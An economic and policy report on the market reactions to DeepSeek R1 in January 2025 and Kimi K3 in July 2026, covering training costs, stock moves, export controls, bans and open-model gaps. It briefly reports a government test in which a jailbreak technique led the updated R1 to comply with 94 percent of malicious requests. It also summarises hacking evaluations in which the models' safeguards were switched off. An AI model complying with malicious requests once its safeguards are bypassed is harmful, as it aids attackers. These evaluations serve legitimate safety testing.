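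| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training of V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total for V3** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The total leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips, earlier research, and DeepSeek's experiments to choose its design. DeepSeek said it had excluded the research and experiments, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out, but the caveat got lost as the number spread. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model for under $6 million, or 3 to 5 percent of what o1 had reportedly cost to develop. That compared the cost of one V3 training run with the cost of developing a different kind of model.

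The figure for the training run itself is credible, and outsiders could check it. A language model needs about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2,664,000 chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of the H800's rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs commonly reach that rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used existing formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, and concluded that the model followed the known relationship between size, data and computing.

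SemiAnalysis, a chip industry consultancy, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The estimate is rough because SemiAnalysis had no access to the company's books. It is compatible with the $5.576 million figure, which covers one training run, because a laboratory can use the same servers for hundreds of experiments and several models.

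The fairest comparison is with cost estimates for other models' final training runs. Taboga cites Stanford University's figures of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. V3 was much cheaper than either, although GPT-4 was more than two years older.

### A month's notice and a week's delay

Specialists noticed V3's low cost at once. On December 26, 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget", as Maginative reported. He added that people had thought this level of ability required about 16,000 chips, and that DeepSeek had used 2,048. Investors showed no alarm, and Nvidia's shares closed at a record $149.43 in early January.

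| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of a reasoning model |
| December 26 | DeepSeek releases V3 and its training cost |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 on a US market holiday |
| January 21 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers |
| January 24 | R1 ties for first place on Chatbot Arena |
| January 26 | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
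| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent |

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, traced the delay in public attention. They searched for the word "DeepSeek" in posts from 17 groups on the social network Bluesky, six with an interest in AI and eleven from academic fields. After R1's release, posts rose slightly in the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers and computer scientists. Most other groups stayed nearly silent until January 27. Among the groups with enough data, activity peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after that date, except among activists in favor of AI, where it peaked after 2.9 days.

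Bluesky users are not a sample of investors. The peaks also came after the crash, so the crash probably caused much of the discussion. The small early rise still fits the history of the cost figure. People who followed AI closely heard the news first, and the popularity of DeepSeek's app and the fall in share prices later brought it to everyone else.

The app's success showed that ordinary people found the model useful, which investors could judge more easily than a technical report. It provided no new information about training costs. Also, an investor who had understood the report in December and sold Nvidia would not have profited until others came to agree.

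### The sell-off on January 27

Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value in one day, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). That was more than twice the previous one-day record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024, according to The Edge Singapore. The record partly reflects how large Nvidia had become. Its shares had fallen by a larger percentage on a day in March 2020.

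The other losses were mostly in companies that supply AI data centers. The figures come from The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* and Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025).

| Company or index | Business | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
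| Nvidia | Chips | −17% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chips | −9.2% |
| Alphabet | AI models, search, cloud computing | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Meta | Social media, open-weight models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

Shares in power companies fell more than Nvidia's because investors had bought them expecting data centers to need enormous amounts of electricity. Apple and Meta could expect to benefit from cheaper AI, since Apple had spent much less on AI than its rivals and Meta used it mainly to improve its own services.

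The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent. Nvidia made up about 6.5 percent of the index, so its 17 percent fall accounts for roughly 1.1 points of that. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes part of the reaction, though this makes little difference to the estimate for Nvidia. Even if its shares normally moved twice as much as the market, the market's fall would explain only 3 of the 17 points.

Some analysts disagreed with the sellers that day. Brian Colello of Morningstar expected cloud companies to keep buying every AI chip they could get, because demand still exceeded supply. He kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The price fell from about $143 to about $118, which took it from above his estimate to below it.

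### What the event studies found

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, asked whether investors expected companies that use AI to gain from R1. Zhao searched the 2023 and 2024 earnings calls of 3,474 American companies for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". The 733 companies that used at least one formed the high-exposure group. The sample left out companies that develop major AI models or make computers and chips.

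Zhao found that the high-exposure companies earned abnormal returns 1.2 percentage points higher than the others from January 21 to 28, after adjusting for industry, size, profitability and other traits. Together these companies were worth about $16.7 trillion, so the gain comes to about $200 billion. Companies that had discussed only older kinds of AI did not gain.

Zhao suggests that R1 helped companies because it was cheap and because they could run it on their own servers, without sending confidential data to an outside firm. Zhao cites estimates that the chips for running a compressed version of the full model cost $100,000 to $120,000. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was stronger among small and young companies, which have less money to spend on AI, and among those with high research spending or many close competitors, which have more secrets to protect.

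Other news in those six trading days could also have favored companies interested in AI. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, and the Stargate announcement followed a day later. Zhao also tested companies that had talked about tariffs and, separately, the six trading days before the release, and found no similar gain in either case. The high-exposure companies also kept outperforming for about a month. The July 2025 draft is preliminary, but these results make a temporary burst of enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

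Zhao found an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent for suppliers, a group that combined seven large technology companies with American makers of computers and electronic equipment, many of them small. The average counts each firm equally, so it understates the loss in dollars, most of which fell on a few large chipmakers. Suppliers that had talked about generative AI before R1's release lost more than those that had not.

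In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, Li studied 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China and used the CSI 300, an index of large companies, to represent the market.

| Group | Abnormal return, 10 trading days after release | 20 trading days after release |
|---|---|---|
| All 152 companies | +5.9% | +3.6% |
| 38 suppliers of computing power | +15.1% | +28.7% |
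| 99 companies that apply AI | +4.9% | −1.4% |
| All 152, measured against smaller companies (CSI 1000) | +1.1% | −4.2% |

Li describes the two benchmarks as consistent, but the last row shows that the 20-day gain becomes a loss when the firms are compared with smaller companies, which most of them probably resemble more closely. Li's tests also overstate statistical significance because they count each company on each day as a separate observation, which turns 152 companies into 3,192 data points for the 20-day window.

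The gain for computing suppliers is large enough to take more seriously. Shares in Chinese chip and server makers rose on the same news that had sent American ones down. Chinese investors may have expected a rush to run DeepSeek's models in China, on equipment from domestic suppliers that American export controls shielded from competition with Nvidia. Other news also contributed. Before the 20-day window closed, President Xi Jinping met leading technology executives, and Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in computing over three years.

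Zhao found a larger effect for AI users in China than in the United States. Zhao also surveyed 925 Chinese companies, most of them in March 2025, and 23 percent said they had already deployed DeepSeek, while 32 percent said they planned to.

### Why investors could be right about users and wrong about chips

Companies that use AI gain from lower AI prices whatever happens to chip sales. Nvidia loses only if the saving in computing per task outweighs the growth in the number of tasks. Investors could therefore judge the companies that use AI correctly and still be wrong about Nvidia.

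If a new model needs a tenth of the computing for each answer, demand for chips halves when people ask for five times as many answers and doubles when they ask for twenty times as many. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the paradox as the sell-off began. He had reason to hope that it applied, because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers.

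Later figures support him. Taboga reports weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different AI models.

| Week beginning | Total tokens | Closed models from four leading US companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

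Total use on OpenRouter grew about 109-fold in eighteen months. Even if the computing needed for each token had fallen tenfold, total computing would still have risen about elevenfold. The American companies lost most of their share, but use of their models grew almost fortyfold. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use. Some of its growth also came from customers who switched to it from elsewhere.

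Spending by the largest chip buyers is better evidence, because it covers most of Nvidia's market. The companies reported these figures to investors, and Amazon's include spending on warehouses.

| Company | 2025 spending forecast, made January–February 2025 | Actual 2025 spending | 2026 forecast, made early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Amazon | About $100 billion | About $130 billion | About $200 billion |
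| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which investors had feared would fall, almost doubled from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

These figures don't prove that R1 increased demand for chips. Demand could also have risen because reasoning models produce far more tokens per question than earlier models, and because companies began to use AI agents that work for hours without supervision. Both trends had started before R1. But the figures do contradict the simple prediction that cheaper models would leave data centers with too many chips.

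Nvidia's share price is harder to interpret. It rose nearly 9 percent the day after the crash, and by February 18 it was above its pre-crash level, according to The Japan Times (2025). Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* reported that it then fell to just above $94 in April amid new tariffs and trade restrictions, before closing at a record $154.31 in June. On July 9 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion (Fortune (2025)). The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* put the gain by January 2026 at 58 percent. If that is measured from the close on January 27, the shares were about 31 percent above their price before the crash.

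Even so, a fall of 17 percent would have been about right if investors thought R1 had a one-in-three chance of halving Nvidia's value and would otherwise have no effect on it. Nvidia's value did not halve in the end. But it is hard to explain why those investors saw so little risk in December, when the same cost figure was already available.

Their view of AI users has proved more accurate. Prices fell across the industry, and by 2026 some American companies were moving work to Chinese models. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly switched all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Not every price cut was a response to R1. OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on January 31, but had announced it in December.

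### Was R1 ahead of the trend?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold each year. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's efficiency but not China's strength as a rival.

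*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) independently estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an estimated cost of $79 million. At that rate, an equally good model would have cost about $7 million by December 2024, or about $3 million at Amodei's faster rate. V3 cost $5.6 million and was better than the original GPT-4, so by this rough comparison it was close to the trend or modestly ahead of it.

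The size of the market's reaction looks strange, because costs were already falling at that pace when companies planned their data centers. But few investors had expected a Chinese company with restricted access to chips to keep up with the trend. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek also published its method and weights, which made the technique available to every other laboratory, so the main change was that more organizations could build such a model.

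### Bans and privacy orders

President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" on the day of the crash. The earliest official actions concerned the DeepSeek app, which stored users' data in China, and had little to do with industrial competition.

| Measure | Date in 2025 | What existed before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on government devices | From late January | A 2022 law against TikTok on US federal devices |
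| Italian and South Korean orders | January 30 and February 15 | Privacy laws, and Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 |
| License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 9 | Discussions under President Joe Biden |
| Support for open models in the AI Action Plan | July 23 | A 2024 Commerce Department report against restricting them |
| CAISI's evaluation | September 30 | A government testing institute, founded in 2023 |

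Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on January 28 what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and two days later the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads in mid-February and allowed them again in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

The US Navy warned its members against using DeepSeek on January 24, before the crash. Texas banned the app from state devices on January 31, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on February 4. The Czech government adopted a similar rule in July. These bans cost almost nothing, and they were quick because governments had already written such rules for TikTok.

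Congress moved more slowly. In February, members introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and in June a bipartisan group proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival countries. That act had not passed by August 2026, according to Taboga. Congress did include a narrower ban, covering the Defense Department, in the annual defense act of December 2025.

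The bans addressed a real but limited privacy risk. Anyone could run R1 on servers in the United States without sending data to China, and Microsoft and Amazon offered it to their cloud customers within days. Banning the app also had no effect on DeepSeek's ability to build models.

### Chips, open models and an official test

The House of Representatives' committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16. It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some possibly obtained in violation of export controls. The copying charge concerned distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say DeepSeek did not deliberately add such material in the last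 phase of V3's main training. Neither the paper nor the committee's report resolves the charge, since DeepSeek has not published its training data.

A week earlier, the government had told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with existing export controls. It is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which suits it to running models more than to training them. R1 made the chip's ability to run models look more important, because reasoning models write long answers. The committee's leaders had cited DeepSeek in late January when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20.

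Biden's officials had already discussed restricting the H20, and on January 13, a week before R1's release, they issued a broad new rule on AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. R1 probably made the H20 restriction more likely, but the restriction also came in April, at the height of the wider trade conflict with China.

Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $8 billion in sales in the quarter from May to July, according to Value the Markets' *Nvidia is again Wall Street's most valuable company*. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Officials linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earth minerals. Nothing had happened since April to make DeepSeek look less capable, so the reversal suggests that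 trade bargaining mattered more to the decision than R1 did.

R1's influence is clearer in the policy on open models. The AI Action Plan of July 23 called for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values" and described them as a way to set global standards. R1 did not cause the plan, which Trump had ordered on January 23, four days before the crash, to replace Biden's AI policy. In 2024, the Commerce Department had also advised against restricting open weights, but it had weighed their risks against their benefits, while the plan treated open models as a means of competing abroad. The plan offered researchers and start-ups better access to computing power but no large new budget.

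American companies also changed course. On January 31, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, its first open language models since 2019.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30. It compared R1, its May update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every one, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used a common technique for getting around safety training, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

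These results are weak evidence about the gap in January, because all four American models came out after R1. CAISI's finding on cost is more relevant to the sell-off. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average to run, so within eight months of the crash at least one American company had matched DeepSeek on price. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue against relying on Chinese AI, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat CAISI's tests on them.

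## Kimi K3, July 2026

On July 16, 2026, eighteen months after R1, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a leading index of AI ability. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent in two days, as much as it had on the day of the DeepSeek crash. But K3 was not especially cheap, and shares in other Chinese AI companies fell the most.

### A large model at a high price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. In the launch post on Kimi's website, Moonshot called it the first open model of this size. The company conceded that K3 "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

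Outside testers mostly agreed. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge. It finished behind the same two models and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 did better on tests that resemble office work. Only Fable 5 beat it on one that requires long business projects ending in a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. K3 also ranked first on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for building web pages. Arena's chief executive said it might be "the single biggest release of the year" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

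Taboga compares K3's prices and speed with those of its rivals. The fourth column is the cost of running Artificial Analysis's whole set of tests on each model.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
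| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, China) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI, US) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used about 130 million of them in the tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, K3's output cost about $1,950, or 80 percent of its total testing cost. The full set of tests therefore cost only 29 percent less with K3 than with Sol, and more than three times as much as with GLM-5.2. This total is the best available measure of cost per completed task, although it includes the cost of tasks that a model failed.

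K3 was also slow, taking about two and a half minutes to produce a 5,000-token answer, twice as long as Sol. R1, by contrast, had been far cheaper than its closest American rival.

K3's size probably explains part of its price. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so holding it fills the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Moonshot was also short of computing power, which gave it little reason to cut prices. Within days of the release, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because its servers could not meet demand. Moonshot has not said what hardware it used to train K3 and, unlike DeepSeek, did not claim at release that training was cheap.

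Nobody outside Moonshot could download K3 on July 16. The company promised the weights by July 27 and later released them under a custom license, according to TechInformed. When investors first reacted, K3 was available only as an online service and the weights had only been promised.

### Comparing the two sell-offs

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured how prices moved around both releases. The R1 window covers one trading day, from the close on Friday, January 24, 2025, to the close on Monday, January 27. The K3 window covers two, from the close on July 15, 2026, to the close on July 17.

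| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
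| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | n/a | −35.1% |

Taboga argues that the two releases gave investors different information. R1 suggested that good models might need far fewer chips, so investors sold chipmakers. K3 did not suggest this, but it added a strong competitor at roughly existing prices. This most threatened companies that sold similar models and little else, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open model that could take in both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they have other businesses and existing customers to sell them to.

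Taboga did not separate K3's effect from the effects of the earnings reports, the chip sell-off and the fighting with Iran, which all happened over the same days. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less reliable than the rest. Neither company had listed shares, so Taboga used futures on their expected share prices. These futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin.

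The index's matching 1.5 percent falls are probably a coincidence. In January 2025 Nvidia alone accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of the fall. Even if Nvidia made up a tenth of the index by July 2026, its 4.6 percent loss would explain less than half a point. World shares also fell almost twice as much in the second window, which suggests investors were worried about more than American technology.

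### Which losses K3 can explain

Moonshot's launch post gives no hour of release. If Moonshot used the Beijing date, July 16, K3 was out by noon on Thursday, July 16, in New York, two and a half hours after trading opened. Investors there could then have known about K3 for at least part of both trading days. American officials also date the release to July 16. If they meant the American date, K3 appeared between midnight and noon on Thursday, New York time, but they may have copied Moonshot's date. O'Brien writes that K3 took the American industry by surprise on Friday, so the news also took time to spread.

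This uncertainty matters most for Alphabet, whose shares dropped on Thursday after reports that its subsidiary Google had delayed a Gemini model. The delay alone was reason enough for investors to sell, and K3 may have made it look worse. Taboga's two-day figure of −6.5 percent does not distinguish the effect of the delay from any effect of K3. Meta lost almost as much, which the Gemini delay does not explain well.

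Chip shares were already falling before K3 came out, so it cannot have started their decline, although a TechTimes headline on July 20 credited it with wiping $3.3 trillion from chip stocks. If Nvidia's shares normally moved twice as much as the market, the market's fall would account for 3 of the 4.6 percentage points that Nvidia lost. The remaining 1.6 points are well within its ordinary two-day fluctuations. The same calculation for R1 in January 2025 leaves 14 points. Nvidia also fell less than the semiconductor index in July 2026, whereas it fell much more than the index in January 2025. If investors had feared lower demand for AI chips, Nvidia should have been among the worst hit, because it sells the most of them.

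The case that K3 caused Zhipu's losses is much stronger. General bad news about China or technology would also have hurt Alibaba and Tencent, which barely moved. By the usual statistical standard, chance could explain Zhipu's two-day fall of 35.1 percent only if its daily returns had a standard deviation of almost 13 percentage points, which is very high even for a volatile share. The equivalent figure for MiniMax is only about 6 points, which is possible for a young AI company, so the evidence that K3 caused its fall is weaker.

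Zhipu's investors may have sold too much. GLM-5.2 remained far cheaper and faster than K3, so customers who cared mainly about price had little reason to leave. By October Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3, topped a ranking of open models by hacking ability. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the whole response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after R1, but expected K3 to threaten revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

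### What the government tests found

On July 23, a week after the release, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability. Its main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the browser to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

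The gap was widest at the last stage. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also included a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it six and seven times.

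These results are preliminary. The testers ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The comparison also overstates what ordinary users could do with the American models, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

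K3 was therefore much closer to the frontier in coding and office work than in hacking. The joint test showed that K3's overall ranking of third was a poor guide to its hacking ability, which worried security officials most. The test provided little evidence about coding and office work, so it did not show that the excitement about K3's abilities in those areas was wrong.

### Three months behind or ten

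Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. Most of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so this is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, K3 when its weights came out | 95 days |
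| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |

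*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis. By this measure, Kimi K3's gap at release was about five weeks shorter than R1's 130 days a year and a half earlier, which was real progress but not a sudden jump. Epoch AI, a research group, gets a similar figure from its own index, which combines many tests.

*How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on its private tests. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. The paper also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and larger afterwards, which conflicts with Raschka's trend. SemiAnalysis warns against relying on a fixed set of tests, and judges that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many economically valuable coding tasks that R1 could not.

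The gap depends on the length of the task, even for the same model and subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AISI, found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on 70 short hacking problems but almost seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI had less confidence in the second figure because it came from fewer tests, and could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

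A gap measured in months also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, although the model had not changed. K3 itself lost its place within days of its release, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out and took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. All these estimates also leave out models that American companies had built but not released.

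How large a difference in ability a lag of a few months represents depends on how fast models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured in human working time. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If it doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

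Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on October 23. The model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model was still good at hacking. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026).

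*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither could break into the hardest network, which had no known weakness. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had already broken into it. The British institute concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. But both sides had improved, so anyone could now download a model with hacking abilities that only closed models had in June.

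### The argument over copying

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained K3's quality by accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and of having Nvidia chips that export controls should have kept from it, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, tool use and multistep reasoning. K3's best results later came in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, and Beijing calls the accusations groundless.

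Distillation may be less useful for long tasks than for short ones. A model that imitates another learns from the situations its teacher encountered, and after a mistake of its own it may be in a situation the teacher never faced. Taboga gives a simple formula for this. If the copy has a chance ε of straying at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

A 1 percent chance at each step compounds to about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. American companies also hide most of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

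The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other things. K3's stalled attacks on the simulated network fit this idea, but its second place on long business projects does not, because a distilled model that could not recover from mistakes should have struggled there too. A simpler possibility is that American models had improved very quickly at hacking that spring and Moonshot had not yet caught up.

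The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around June 9, five weeks before K3. In that time, Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers for the last stages of training, but probably could not have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around them. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In a later Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies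 has the training data needed to settle the disagreement.

### What Washington adopted and what it discussed

K3 revived proposals to restrict Chinese models, some of which dated from 2025. On July 24 Nvidia and many other technology companies, including most American AI laboratories, opposed them in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software and welcomed the outcome.

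| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in the Defense Department | December 2025 | Adopted, seven months before K3 |
| No Adversarial AI Act, covering federal agencies | Introduced June 2025 | Not passed by August 2026 |
| General ban on Chinese open models | Summer 2026 | Discussed |
| Advisory on distillation | September 2026 | Issued, but only as a warning |
| Disclosure requirement | Reported in November 2026 | Discussed |
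| Ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | November 2026 | Recommended by two House committee chairmen |

The chairmen's report of November 20 named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as companies that used Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted the United States to build better open models of its own. The AI Action Plan had set much the same goal in July 2025.

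In the four and a half months after K3's release, the main federal action was an advisory. After R1, officials had quickly banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. A ban on open-weight models would have been harder to write because many American companies already ran them on their own computers and had built products on them.

### Would restrictions help?

The privacy argument is strong for Moonshot's own service. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence agencies, so a government office or a bank has good reason not to send Moonshot confidential documents. As with R1, the argument does not apply to a copy of the model on an American company's servers.

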